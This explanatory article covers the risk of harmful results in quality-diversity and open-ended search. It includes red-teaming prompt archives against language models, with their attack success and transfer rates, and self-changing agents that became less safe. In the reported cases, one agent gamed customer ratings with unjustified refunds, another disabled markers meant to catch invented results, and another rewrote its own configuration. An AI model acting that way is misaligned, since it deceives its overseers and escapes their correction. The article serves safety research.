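# Handling harmful results in quality-diversity and open-ended search

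## What does a search that keeps every niche do?

Quality-diversity search is a family of computer search methods that look for the best solution of each kind instead of one best solution overall. Open-ended search, a related but looser idea, is meant to keep producing new and learnable results without a fixed end goal. Engineers use these methods to design robots and improve software, and AI researchers use them to find weaknesses in language models. The search stores its results in an archive, which also supplies the starting points for new attempts. The archive can keep a solution because it is different, even if it scores badly, and it can keep a dangerous solution for the same reason. Few research groups have written about how to handle dangerous results, so much of the usable advice comes from older fields such as malware research and biosafety.

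An ordinary optimizer searches for the solution that scores highest on a single measure. It discards lower-scoring solutions and returns the best one, or at most a few.

A quality-diversity search returns a whole collection, typically a few thousand solutions according to Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, a survey of the field. Let x be a candidate solution. Its fitness f(x) is a number for how well it performs, and its descriptor d(x) is a set of measured features that show what kind of solution it is. For a six-legged robot, x might be a list of settings for the gait, d(x) the direction in which the robot ends up walking, and f(x) how well it walks. The aim is to find, for every possible descriptor value z, the solution that has that descriptor and the highest fitness:

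$$x^*(z) = \arg\max_{x} f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x) = z$$

This can be read as a separate optimization problem for each z, but d(x) is unknown until x is run, so the search cannot directly target a kind of solution it lacks. Separate searches would also throw away useful results. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues point out that settings that make the robot turn right are useless when searching for a way to walk forward, but they are good candidates for the "turn right" entry and may be a useful starting point for other directions. The field's main assumption is that solving all the problems together is faster than solving them one by one.

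Descriptors can take infinitely many values, so the aim as written would need infinite memory, as *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (2026) notes. Searches usually avoid this by dividing the descriptor space into a finite number of niches, or cells. Each solution in the archive is called a member, and the member with the highest fitness in each niche is that niche's elite.

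*Quality Diversity* (Pugh and colleagues, 2016) explains that this kind of search treats every part of the descriptor space as equally important, so it must not drift away from regions where performance is poor. That assumption is sensible for a robot that may one day need an unusual gait, but less so when one of the regions contains solutions that nobody should run.

### The MAP-Elites loop

The best-known algorithm of this type is MAP-Elites (multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites). A phenotype is the finished solution, such as a robot, as opposed to its code or blueprint. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the default version, which can be summarized in six steps.

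1. Seed: generate a number of random solutions, run each one, and put the best one found for each cell into that cell.
2. Pick a parent: choose a filled cell at random, with the same chance for each.
3. Mutate: copy the parent and change the copy at random. Some versions also mix two parents.
4. Evaluate: run the child, in simulation or in reality, and record its fitness and its descriptor.
5. Place: look up the cell that matches the descriptor.
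6. Replace: store the child if the cell is empty or if the child scores higher than the elite there, and in the second case discard the old elite. Otherwise discard the child.

Steps two to six repeat until time or computing power runs out, or until the archive reaches a target, such as a given share of filled cells. It matters for safety that a child has to run before anyone knows its niche, and that replacement depends only on fitness and cell.

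Mouret and Clune had some evidence that the method works. In one experiment, they evolved small neural networks to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina and sorted them into a 512 by 512 grid by connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm, random sampling and an earlier quality-diversity method on all four measures, including the score of the single best network, which is what the conventional algorithm tries to maximize. The paper was a preliminary draft, and Mouret and Clune planned to redo every experiment before final publication. They also traced the ancestry of four elites and found that the lines of descent passed through many distant regions of the grid. The usual argument for keeping poor members is that some are stepping stones, which have little value themselves but turn out to have valuable descendants.

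### Nine cells for delivery drones

Suppose a company evolves controllers, the programs that steer its delivery drones, in a simulator. A controller's fitness is the number of parcels it delivers in a simulated hour. The descriptor has two features, average speed (slow, medium or fast) and average altitude (low, middle or high), which gives a grid of nine cells. "Low" means below ten meters, where there are people and balconies.

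The three random seed controllers occupy different cells. Controller A flies low at slow speed and delivers 14 parcels, B flies at medium altitude and medium speed and delivers 22, and C flies low at medium speed and delivers 18.

The search picks C as a parent, and the mutation raises its target speed. The child, D, flies fast just above the street, overshoots most of its drop points and delivers 2 parcels. D is a failure by ordinary standards, but the cell for fast, low flight is empty, so D goes in and becomes the elite of its niche.

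Next the search picks B. Its child, E, has the same speed and altitude class and delivers 25 parcels, so E replaces B in the grid. Unless somebody kept a separate log, B's code is lost. Finally, A produces a child, F, which also flies slowly and low but delivers only 9 parcels, fewer than A, so F never enters the grid.

| Altitude | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | empty | empty | empty |
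| Middle | empty | E: 25 parcels | empty |
| Low | A: 14 parcels | C: 18 parcels | D: 2 parcels |

An ordinary optimizer with the same luck would have returned only E. MAP-Elites returns four controllers, and D has the same one-in-four chance as E of becoming the next parent. Outside the simulator, D could badly hurt somebody, but the company chose to score parcels and measure speed and altitude, so nothing in the search records injuries.

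Researchers commonly judge such an archive by two numbers. The first, coverage, is the share of cells the search has filled, here four of nine, or 44 percent. Mouret and Clune count only the cells that some solution could fill, since physics may rule out certain combinations. If the battery made fast flight at high altitude impossible, the drone archive's coverage would be four out of eight. In practice, nobody may know which cells are impossible to fill, and an empty cell can also mean that the search missed a solution that exists.

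Coverage says nothing about quality, so Pugh and colleagues use a second measure, the QD-score, which adds up the fitness of all the elites. *GAE* (2026), which concerns the evolution of programs for scientific discovery, gives it as a formula for an archive A with a set of cells C:

$$\mathrm{QD}(A) = \sum_{c \in C,\ c\ \text{filled}} f(A[c])$$

For the drones, the QD-score is 14 + 18 + 25 + 2 = 59. It started at 54 with the three seeds, rose to 56 when D arrived and to 59 when E replaced B. *GAE* adds that the score can never fall, because a newcomer must strictly beat the old elite to replace it. That is true as long as no fitness is negative, because a controller with a fitness of minus 5 would enter an empty cell and lower the total.

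Coverage and QD-score both rose when the search added D, the most dangerous controller in the grid. A researcher who followed the run only through those two metrics would see a small improvement.

### Archives with other rules

How much a search retains, and for what reason, depends on the rule for admission, and MAP-Elites is only one choice.

Novelty search, an older method by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, ignores fitness. In the version that Pugh and colleagues ran, a candidate's reward was its total distance, in descriptor space, from the 20 most similar behaviors among the current population and an archive of past ones. The archive held at most 2,500 behaviors and dropped the least novel ones when full. It records where the search has already been, so that the search does not keep returning to the same behaviors. In the drone example, D would earn a high reward for being unlike everything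 else. E would earn little because it flies much as B does, and its three extra parcels would not add to its reward. Novelty search with local competition also takes quality into account, by rewarding a candidate for outscoring its nearest neighbors as well as for being novel.

Some archives have no grid. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe a type that admits a new solution if it lies farther than a set distance from every existing member, or if it scores better than its closest neighbor. Without fixed cells, such an archive can suffer from erosion, in which slightly less unusual solutions with better scores gradually replace the members at the edge.

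Other archives hold several members per cell. One variant in Pugh and colleagues' study has two slots in each cell, and a newcomer that loses to the elite still has a 30 percent chance of entering the second slot, whatever its score. Controller F, which MAP-Elites discarded, might survive under that rule. The purpose is again to keep stepping stones, because strict replacement can halt the search if every route to a better controller leads through worse ones.

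The most inclusive archives keep every variant that works at all. For the drones, that would mean all six controllers, including B, the displaced elite. Keeping everything helps anyone who later wants to trace where a harmful member came from, but it also preserves the harmful members, and the archive never shrinks.

### When a search counts as open-ended

Once MAP-Elites has filled all nine cells of a grid, it can only improve the elites it has, and an observer who has studied them for a while will see few surprises. Open-ended search is supposed to avoid this, though researchers long disagreed about what the term meant.

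*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, defines open-endedness relative to an observer. The observer watches a system's products in sequence and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both novel and learnable. They are novel if, whenever the observer stopped learning, some later product would always be harder to predict. They are learnable if seeing more of the history improves the observer's predictions of later products.

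The requirements of novelty and learnability each exclude some systems. A television showing random static is learnable, since a viewer soon learns the statistics of the noise, but after that it offers nothing new. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels is novel but not learnable, because the past channels do not help the viewer predict the next. Whether a system meets both requirements also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find the designs novel but learn nothing from them, a student of aerospace engineering finds them novel and learns from them, and a superintelligent alien understands them at once and is not surprised.

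An open-ended system can also stop producing novelty. The paper's example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned to solve an expanding range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. Its novelty leveled off after about a month of training because the task space and the size of its neural network were limited, so the paper describes it as open-ended only up to that point.

The definition lets the observer decide which features of a product are worth predicting. It does not require the products to be useful or safe, so a stream of increasingly inventive malware could satisfy it for a human analyst.

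### What the members are, and AlphaEvolve

The danger in an archive depends heavily on what it holds. Some archives hold text prompts, such as those Rainbow Teaming collects to expose weaknesses in language models. Others hold programs, including agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks by themselves. Still others hold physical designs. For example, Mouret and Clune suggest evolving drug molecules, with efficacy as the fitness and size, cost and perishability as the descriptor. A prompt does nothing until somebody sends it to a model, and a molecule does nothing until somebody makes it, but the search has to run a program to score it.

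The most prominent system that evolves programs is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025 (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*). The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve then takes a parent program from its database, along with others as inspiration, and asks a language model to edit the parent instead of changing it at random. It runs the edited program through the evaluator and stores promising results for later rounds. Using this loop, it found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

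Novikov and colleagues write that the database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with island models, in which several populations evolve mostly separately. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that they give no further detail, so the specifics here come from OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart. In OpenEvolve, each island has its own grid, based on features such as a program's complexity and its difference from the other programs. A child stays on its parent's island and must beat the program already in its cell. A separate list tracks the top programs across all islands. *RankEvolve* (2026) uses much the same arrangement to evolve search-engine algorithms, sorting programs by code length and by how far their text differs from the population's. At intervals, the best programs on each island migrate to neighboring islands. Anyone removing a program from such a system therefore has to look in more than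 one place.

AlphaEvolve has since become a commercial product. Google opened a private preview in December 2025, and Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced general availability on July 9, 2026, in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. The users they list include the chemical company BASF, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the payments company Klarna. A three-week run at Klarna went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, one experiment can produce up to 100,000 programs, and Gemini 4 Argon has been the default model for writing them since October 26, 2026.

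The same reference shows that the product has moved toward keeping everything. Every program that completes its evaluation joins the pool from which AlphaEvolve selects parents. Selection favors programs with high fitness or, where there are several scores, can favor those with the best trade-offs between them, so a weak program may stay in the pool but rarely or never have offspring. But the service logs the full source code of every mutation it generates, and a customer can retrieve it with a single query.

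## How do harmful members get into an archive, and how dangerous are they?

Harmful members get into archives by four routes. In red teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do, and they use the archive to store the attacks that worked. In other searches, something dangerous may fill a niche only because the niche was empty, or the fitness score may reward harm by mistake. Agents that rewrite parts of themselves can also become less safe unintentionally, even when each change looked like an improvement.

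A red team knows its archive is dangerous and can plan for it. On the other three routes, people don't expect the harm and may not notice it.

### Searching for harm on purpose

The best-known red-teaming archive holds adversarial prompts, which are inputs that lead a language model to produce output it should refuse to give. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapted MAP-Elites to collect them. Its grid crosses 10 risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, with 10 attack styles, and each of the 100 cells holds one prompt.

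Unlike standard MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before it makes the child, favoring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model then rewrites an existing prompt to fit the cell. Rainbow Teaming drops rewrites that are too similar to the parent and sends the others to the model under attack. Another language model judges whether the new response is more harmful than the response to the cell's current prompt. If it is, the new prompt replaces the current one, so every replacement is meant to make the archive more dangerous.

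After 2,000 iterations, about 92 percent of the archived prompts drew unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98 percent did from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures are averages over three runs. GPT-4 classified the responses as safe or unsafe, and it agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. All of these models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

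A comparison in the same study is less dated. Samvelyan and colleagues also tested a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and another that only improved prompts within their own cells, and both did worse than the full method. An attack in one risk category was often a good starting point for an attack in another, so stepping stones help a search for harmful prompts just as they help a search for robot gaits.

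The team then tried each archive on models other than the one it was evolved against. On average, the prompts succeeded about half as often as on the original target, but the rate varied widely. Prompts evolved against Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2 less than 1 percent of the time, while prompts evolved against Vicuna worked on Mistral 93 percent of the time. Attacks generally transferred better from a safer model to a less safe one than the reverse. Prompts evolved against Llama 3 worked 66 percent of the time on GPT-4o, a commercial model that the search had never queried, compared with 12 percent for those evolved against Mistral. (A prompt counted as successful if any of four responses was unsafe.) A lab deciding how carefully to guard a prompt archive should therefore consider how well defended the original target was.

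In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used MAP-Elites to map where several models fail, using the same 625-cell grid for each. The grid is based on two measures of how a request is worded. Two judge models scored each response from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and the highest category score became the prompt's fitness. A cell counted as harmful if its score was above 0.5. Each main run had 15,000 iterations.

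| Target model | Cells filled | Harmful cells | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 (94%) | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 (64%) | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The zero for GPT-5-Mini depends on the threshold. Its highest score was exactly 0.50 and its average was only slightly lower, so a threshold of 0.45 would have produced a very different map. Every other method tested on this model, including random prompting, had the same maximum. One attack method also peaked at 0.50 on GPT-OSS-20B, where other methods reached 1.00. Because the scoring weights the judges' yes-or-no votes and their probabilities equally, the 0.50 maximum may be due partly to the scoring rule and not only to the model's good behavior.

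GPT-5-Mini is not typical of newer models either. Munshi and colleagues tested five more, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3, with a smaller budget of 3,000 queries and found an average of between 71 and 146 harmful cells per model. Twenty-eight cells were harmful for all five. The prompts in those cells may have differed between models, so the overlap shows that the models share weak regions, but not that particular prompts transfer.

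Keeping every niche accounts for only part of this harm. With the same budget on Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites found 370 harmful cells, while PAIR, an attack method that repeatedly refines prompts toward a single goal, found 291. On GPT-OSS-20B, MAP-Elites found 146 and PAIR found 73. Quality-diversity search finds more kinds of failure, but against a weak model an ordinary attack method finds most of them too.

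### Empty cells and flawed scores

The first solution in an empty niche faces no competition, which is how controller D, the fast, low-flying drone, got into its archive.

In a red-teaming archive, the same rule lets in harmless prompts. Rainbow Teaming puts a prompt into an empty cell without comparing it to anything, and Munshi and colleagues required a harm score of only 0.05. Most prompts in a red-teaming archive may therefore be harmless, as the GPT-5-Mini archive suggests.

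The mistake is more serious in an ordinary engineering search, because neither the fitness nor the descriptor measures harm. This is also why there is so little evidence about this route. Labs can't report how many harmful members a search has stored unless they measure harm, and those that measure it have probably already changed the search. It follows directly from the algorithm that harmful members can enter the archive this way, but the published results don't show how common they are.

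The evidence on flawed scores is better, although it comes from systems without quality-diversity archives. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows. A workflow is the sequence of steps that one or more language models follow to handle a task. AFlow started with a single step that wrote an answer, then searched over 20 iterations for workflows that scored well on ordinary programming problems. The winning workflow wrote three answers independently and chose among them in a further step.

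This workflow refused only 5.6 percent of requests for harmful code, compared with 36.3 percent for the original single step, though nothing about it looks dangerous. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent. Shao and colleagues traced part of the problem to the final step, which tended to choose the most detailed answer. That preference is reasonable for ordinary programming problems, but for a malware request it meant choosing a program that really communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages pretending to. A judge that favors thorough answers could likewise select the more harmful candidate in every cell of an archive.

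In a second example, the researchers simulated 100 rounds of a customer-service agent that remembered its past cases, and tested its safety every ten rounds. The results were stable until round 60, when they collapsed. In the logs, the researchers found that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating for it. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings, whether or not customers were entitled to them. Agents can also interfere with the measurement itself; for example, one disabled the markers its developers used to catch invented results.

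### Agents that change themselves

Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for an agent changing itself in ways that lead to harmful results nobody intended. The workflow and refund cases are two examples, and the team looked for others in the agent's language model weights, memory, tools and workflow.

In the clearest result, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote memories summarizing the strategies that had helped. Before this, it refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code. With the memories in its context, it refused 54.4 percent, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The model's weights did not change. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals only to 66.9 percent.

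Changes to the weights had a similar effect. Every model trained on tasks or data it had generated became less safe, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. In a 200-step training run, the decline was gradual, unlike the refund agent's sudden collapse.

To study tools, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. In the second, using that tool carelessly could create a security problem. Agents built on eight models behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5 percent of cases, either because the tool was flawed or because they used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Agents were also poor at spotting other people's malicious code. When the researchers hid such code in copies of popular open-source projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools, the most cautious of six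 models refused 7.3 percent of the time.

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEABENCH* that a simple before-and-after comparison does not show whether a particular failure came from the agent's changes or from chance. Their benchmark therefore pairs each self-changing agent with an otherwise identical one that cannot change. Both act as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The benchmark has 48 sequences of tasks. During the first half of each sequence, the self-changing agent can revise its instructions, memory or tools in response to ordinary feedback. The researchers then freeze it and run the second half as safety tests, all of which an agent can complete safely.

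Across three models and 720 safety tests, the self-changing agents failed 316 times (44 percent) and the fixed agents never failed. The self-changing agents were also more useful, completing 47 percent of the test tasks compared with 36 percent for the fixed agents.

The zero is largely a result of how the tests were selected, which makes the contrast between 316 and zero much less informative than it looks. The researchers started from tests that the fixed agent had passed, then rewrote them up to five times in search of versions that the self-changing agent would fail and the fixed agent would pass. A fairer comparison uses all the candidate tasks that the procedure generated, including the unsuccessful ones. On those tasks, the self-changing agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 percent) and the fixed agents in 833 (24 percent). That difference is far too large to be chance, but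 the tasks were designed to provoke failures, so neither figure measures how often a self-changing assistant will misbehave in normal use.

The benchmark is more useful for showing which parts of an agent become harmful. Agents that could revise their tools and skills failed 55.8 percent of the selected tests, compared with 38.8 percent for those that could revise their instructions and 37.1 percent for those that could revise their memory. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked to. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and blocks risky answers. With Kimi K2.5, it stopped about 90 percent of the harmful outputs that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55 percent of those that came from changed tools, since an agent can reason sensibly and then call a tool that leaks data.

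In both studies, each new version of an agent mostly replaced the last. An archive would keep many versions, so the safe ancestor would still be available after a bad change. But the bad version could also remain in the pool of parents and pass its faulty tool on to many descendants.

### Does novel mean unsafe?

A safety check may not stay valid for long if a member can become dangerous through a series of useful changes. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) generalize this argument to open-ended systems in *Position*. They start from the definition by Hughes and colleagues, under which a system is open-ended if its products remain both novel and learnable to an observer, and add a measure of harm.

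Let h(A) be the harm that a product A causes, and let M<sub>t</sub> be what the observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk of the product is then

$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t]$$

and the product is acceptable if this risk is no higher than some limit ε. Safety certification fails if there are two later times, t′ and then t\*, for which

$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon < R_t(A_{t^*})$$

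The formula describes one product that passes and a later one that does not, so the first result does not show that the second product is safe. The formula is slightly odd because both risks are estimates made at time t. Strictly speaking, this means the observer could already tell that the later product would be too dangerous. A danger the observer could not foresee is more worrying, and to express it, the formula would have to use the later product's actual harm or an estimate made later.

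The refund agent fits that second version well. A safety test at round 50 would have been accurate then but wrong ten rounds later. Sheth and colleagues also cite a report about OpenClaw, a software agent that people run on their own accounts and files. One reportedly set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behavior only two weeks later.

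These cases show that certification can fail, but neither they nor the definition of open-endedness implies that it must fail whenever a system keeps producing novelty. For example, suppose a system composes chess problems forever. Each new batch surprises an observer who stopped studying, while anyone who keeps studying gets better at predicting the next. This system is fully open-ended, but h(A) is zero for every problem it composes.

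Novelty makes a system unsafe only if some of the products within its reach are harmful and it will reach them often enough to matter. Sheth and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that failures of alignment are "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", because one also needs a notion of what people value. But they would still need to show how much harm there is to find, since we could measure the chess system's harm too.

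That claim is more plausible in some domains than in others. It is easy to accept for molecules and for programs that can delete files. For prompts, it depends on the target model. *Manifold of Failure* filled twice as many cells for GPT-5-Mini as for GPT-OSS-20B, but found no harmful cells for GPT-5-Mini and 146 for GPT-OSS-20B, so variety alone was a poor predictor of danger. Across domains, though, a clean sample from an archive's past is little evidence about members that are unlike anything in the sample.

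### How long the danger lasts

Harmful prompts, programs and molecules can all sit in an archive for years without hurting anyone, but the danger they pose changes differently as time passes. The comparison below is based mostly on reasoning about each kind of member, since nobody seems to have tracked a mixed collection over time.

| Kind of member | What has to happen before it does harm | How long it stays dangerous |
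|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Somebody sends it to a vulnerable model | Until the developer changes or withdraws the model, but indefinitely for downloaded copies |
| Program | Somebody runs it, or the search does so to score it | As long as suitable machines exist, unless a vendor fixes the flaw it exploits |
| Agent | It runs with access to tools and a language model | Possibly until its model disappears, though its tools and instructions may work with another |
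| Molecule or genetic sequence | Somebody makes it | No expiry date |

Prompts are the harmful members that stop working soonest, because their success depends on how one particular model responds. When Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 on part of their collection, the prompts they had held back almost stopped working. A developer can quickly make such a change to a model it hosts, but not to copies that people have already downloaded, so the original Llama 2 is as vulnerable to those prompts today as it was in 2024. Old prompts can also serve as starting points for new ones, because Rainbow Teaming can start from an existing collection, and a prompt that no longer works may need only a few rewrites to work again.

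*Manifold of Failure* makes a stronger claim, that some of the danger survives a whole class of defenses. Munshi and colleagues consider filters that alter a prompt before it reaches the model, treat similar prompts similarly and leave harmless ones alone. Let x be a harmful prompt, D(x) the filtered version, f the harm score, and dist(x, Z) the distance from x to the nearest harmless prompt. With 0.5 as the threshold, their bound is

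$$f(D(x)) \ge 0.5 - LK \cdot \mathrm{dist}(x, Z)$$

where L is a limit on how fast the harm score can change between neighboring prompts and K is a limit on how far the filter can pull neighbors apart. The team reports no violations in tests with three filters on Llama-3-8B. But it estimated L at 6.75 and K at 13 or more, and with those values the right-hand side falls below zero at a distance of about 0.006. If distance is the distance on the grid, where one cell is 0.04 wide, the bound guarantees almost nothing, because no harm score is below zero anyway.

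In the experiments, a filter that rewrote every prompt left only 27 percent of the previously harmful cells harmful, and the search could fill just 117 cells instead of 394. The two milder filters left 70 and 77 percent of the previously harmful cells harmful. A change in defenses can therefore make much of a prompt archive harmless without any change to the archive itself, but a lab would have to retest the prompts to know how much.

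Harmful programs stay dangerous longer, because code that deletes files or copies data to another server will still work on next year's computers unless it relied on a flaw that someone has since fixed. Malicious code can also do nothing until a particular input triggers it, so an uneventful test run does not prove that a program is safe.

A molecule that is toxic now will still be toxic in fifty years. The best-known warning comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug development company in North Carolina. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how others might misuse its technology. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues had a program that proposes new molecules and normally penalizes those it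 predicts to be toxic. They reversed that part of the score to reward toxicity. In less than six hours, the program listed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, thousands of the structures resembled VX and were predicted to be even more toxic.

The program steered toward a single goal, with no niches and no rule for keeping the best molecule of each kind, so it was not a quality-diversity search. Strictly, the case also belongs with red teaming, because the researchers asked for toxic molecules on purpose. It is still relevant to flawed scores, because a score that penalizes toxicity can differ from one that rewards it by only a sign. In a quality-diversity search, someone who got that sign wrong by accident would fill the archive with toxic molecules, and its QD-score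 would rise.

It is harder to say how dangerous the list was. Urbina and Ekins grew uncomfortable with it and decided not to narrow it down by computer or test any of the substances. The 2026 review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the experiment showed how easily others could redirect such a program, not that the listed molecules are toxic. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programs had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory did not work in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins replied, in effect, that a fast supply of candidates could still speed up someone's work on a weapon.

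In its 2022 commentary, the team withheld the method's details from readers but made them available to the reviewers. It did not report deleting the list of molecules. It noted that the molecules would be easy to erase, but that nobody could erase the knowledge of how to produce them again. Deleting the file removes only part of the risk when a member never expires and can be regenerated in six hours.

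### Would an archive help an attacker?

A harmful member that stays in a locked archive does little damage, so the danger also depends on how useful the archive would be to someone who got hold of it. Samvelyan and colleagues think their method is less likely than simpler ones to attract malicious users because it needs a great deal of computing power and is undirected. Someone who wants a fake news article about a certain public figure, for example, is unlikely to find a prompt for it among 100 prompts for broad categories of harm.

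The argument about cost applies to running the search but not to the finished archive, because the red team has already done the computing and a thief can copy 100 short texts in seconds. The prompts can also work on other models, which makes the copy more valuable because the thief does not need access to the model that the red team attacked. In the 2024 tests, 48 and 66 percent of the prompts in the two archives evolved against Llama models drew unsafe responses from GPT-4o.

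The lack of targeting is a better defense, but results from the same study weaken it. The team also ran the method on 100 specific harmful requests from a public benchmark, making ten prompts for each. One classifier labeled 66 of the 1,000 prompts successful, covering 41 of the requests. The benchmark's own, stricter classifier labeled 8 successful, covering 7 requests. PAIR, which is built for specific requests, did worse according to both classifiers. The method's success rate was low, but anyone can still aim it at a particular request.

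An archive is also sorted by descriptors, which exist to guide the search but work equally well as an index. A reader can go straight to a category of harm and find ten attacks in ten different styles. With an unsorted log of attempts, the same reader would have to test thousands of prompts to find the ones that work. Munshi and colleagues seem to have seen this risk in their own results, since they published the maps of harmful cells but withheld the prompts.

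## Can the search avoid harmful niches without losing its value?

A lab would have fewer harmful results to guard if its search never produced them. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) uses the term "selective discovery" for the problem of finding the desirable solutions in a search space without ever evaluating a catastrophic one.

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark for avoiding unwanted niches, based on an earlier experiment in which MAP-Elites evolved images. That experiment had one niche for each of 1,000 kinds of object, and an image-recognition network scored how convincingly an image showed the object. In the proposed test, the search receives lists of wanted and unwanted niches. It must reach high scores in the wanted niches without ever finding a high-scoring solution in an unwanted one, mainly by choosing which solutions to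 breed from. For example, it might have to evolve a convincing teapot without ever producing a convincing revolver. The meanings of the niches could offer some guidance, since a search that must avoid revolvers should probably not breed from rifles. The researchers also suggested a simpler test, in which the search tries as many new behaviors as possible without once evaluating one that crashes into a wall.

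The first benchmark amounts to a constrained optimization problem. Let W be the wanted niches, U the unwanted ones, π the rule for choosing parents, and x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>T</sub> the candidates that the search evaluates. The aim is to use as few evaluations as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\ T \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{t \le T,\ d(x_t)=w} f(x_t) \ge \theta \ \text{ for every } w \in W$$

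$$\text{and} \quad \Pr\left[\text{for some } t \le T:\ d(x_t) \in U \text{ and } f(x_t) \ge \tau\right] \le \delta$$

The first condition requires every wanted niche to end up with a solution that scores at least θ. The second requires that the chance of the search ever evaluating a solution in an unwanted niche with a score of τ or more be at most δ. "Without ever" means that δ is zero, but Ecoffet and colleagues also ask what must be given up to avoid such solutions at a given level of confidence, which allows a small positive δ.

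The threshold τ makes sense for images, because a low-scoring revolver does not look like a revolver, but it fails for the delivery drones. Controller D flew fast just above the street but delivered only 2 parcels, so a threshold on parcels would classify it as harmless. When the behavior measured by the descriptor is itself dangerous, the rule has to forbid every visit to the niche, whatever the score.

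### Predicting the niche before the run

A candidate's niche is usually known only after the candidate has been run, which is too late to prevent a dangerous run. Avoiding harmful niches therefore requires predicting the niche from the candidate's code or settings, and the prediction will sometimes be wrong.

Even a predictor with a low error rate can let harmful candidates through over a long search. Suppose a search proposes 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are harmful, and the predictor catches 99 percent of the harmful ones. On average one gets through, and the chance that at least one does is 63 percent if the errors are independent. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would require a predictor that misses only about one harmful candidate in 2,000. A stricter predictor would also reject more safe candidates, and probably the most unusual ones, because its training data included nothing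 like them.

Rainbow Teaming partly avoids the problem because it picks the cell before it writes the prompt, so a red team could block a category of harm in advance. However, Samvelyan and colleagues chose this design partly to avoid needing a classifier to sort the prompts. Without one to check the labels, a prompt that belongs in the blocked category could still end up in another.

Nobody appears to have run either of the proposed benchmarks. The closest work is *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (Lim, Reichenbach and Cully, 2022), in which a simulated six-legged robot had to learn to walk in every direction without leaving a safe area. Several neural networks learned from the robot's past movements to predict where a new gait would take it. The search bred new gaits using only these predictions, discarded those likely to end in danger, and had the robot try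 the most novel of the rest. If the robot left the safe area anyway, it stopped exploring and returned using a gait it already knew.

The filter used a safety margin for each position s:

$$m(s) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(s, \Omega) - \beta}{\max_i \mathrm{dist}(s_i, \Omega) - \beta}$$

where Ω is the dangerous area, β is a buffer, and the maximum is the greatest distance from danger that the robot has reached so far. At a minimum, a gait's predicted end position had to have a positive margin. The version in the main comparison also required the robot to head broadly away from the danger.

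In runs of 10,000 evaluations, the robot took an average of 1 step outside the safe area, compared with 908 for ordinary quality-diversity search. The safer method also filled more of the archive. This is encouraging, but the task was easier than selective discovery because the researchers gave the robot a map of the danger, and the danger was a place rather than a kind of behavior. A gait that would take the robot out of the safe area from one spot is harmless from another, so the search could still learn every gait.

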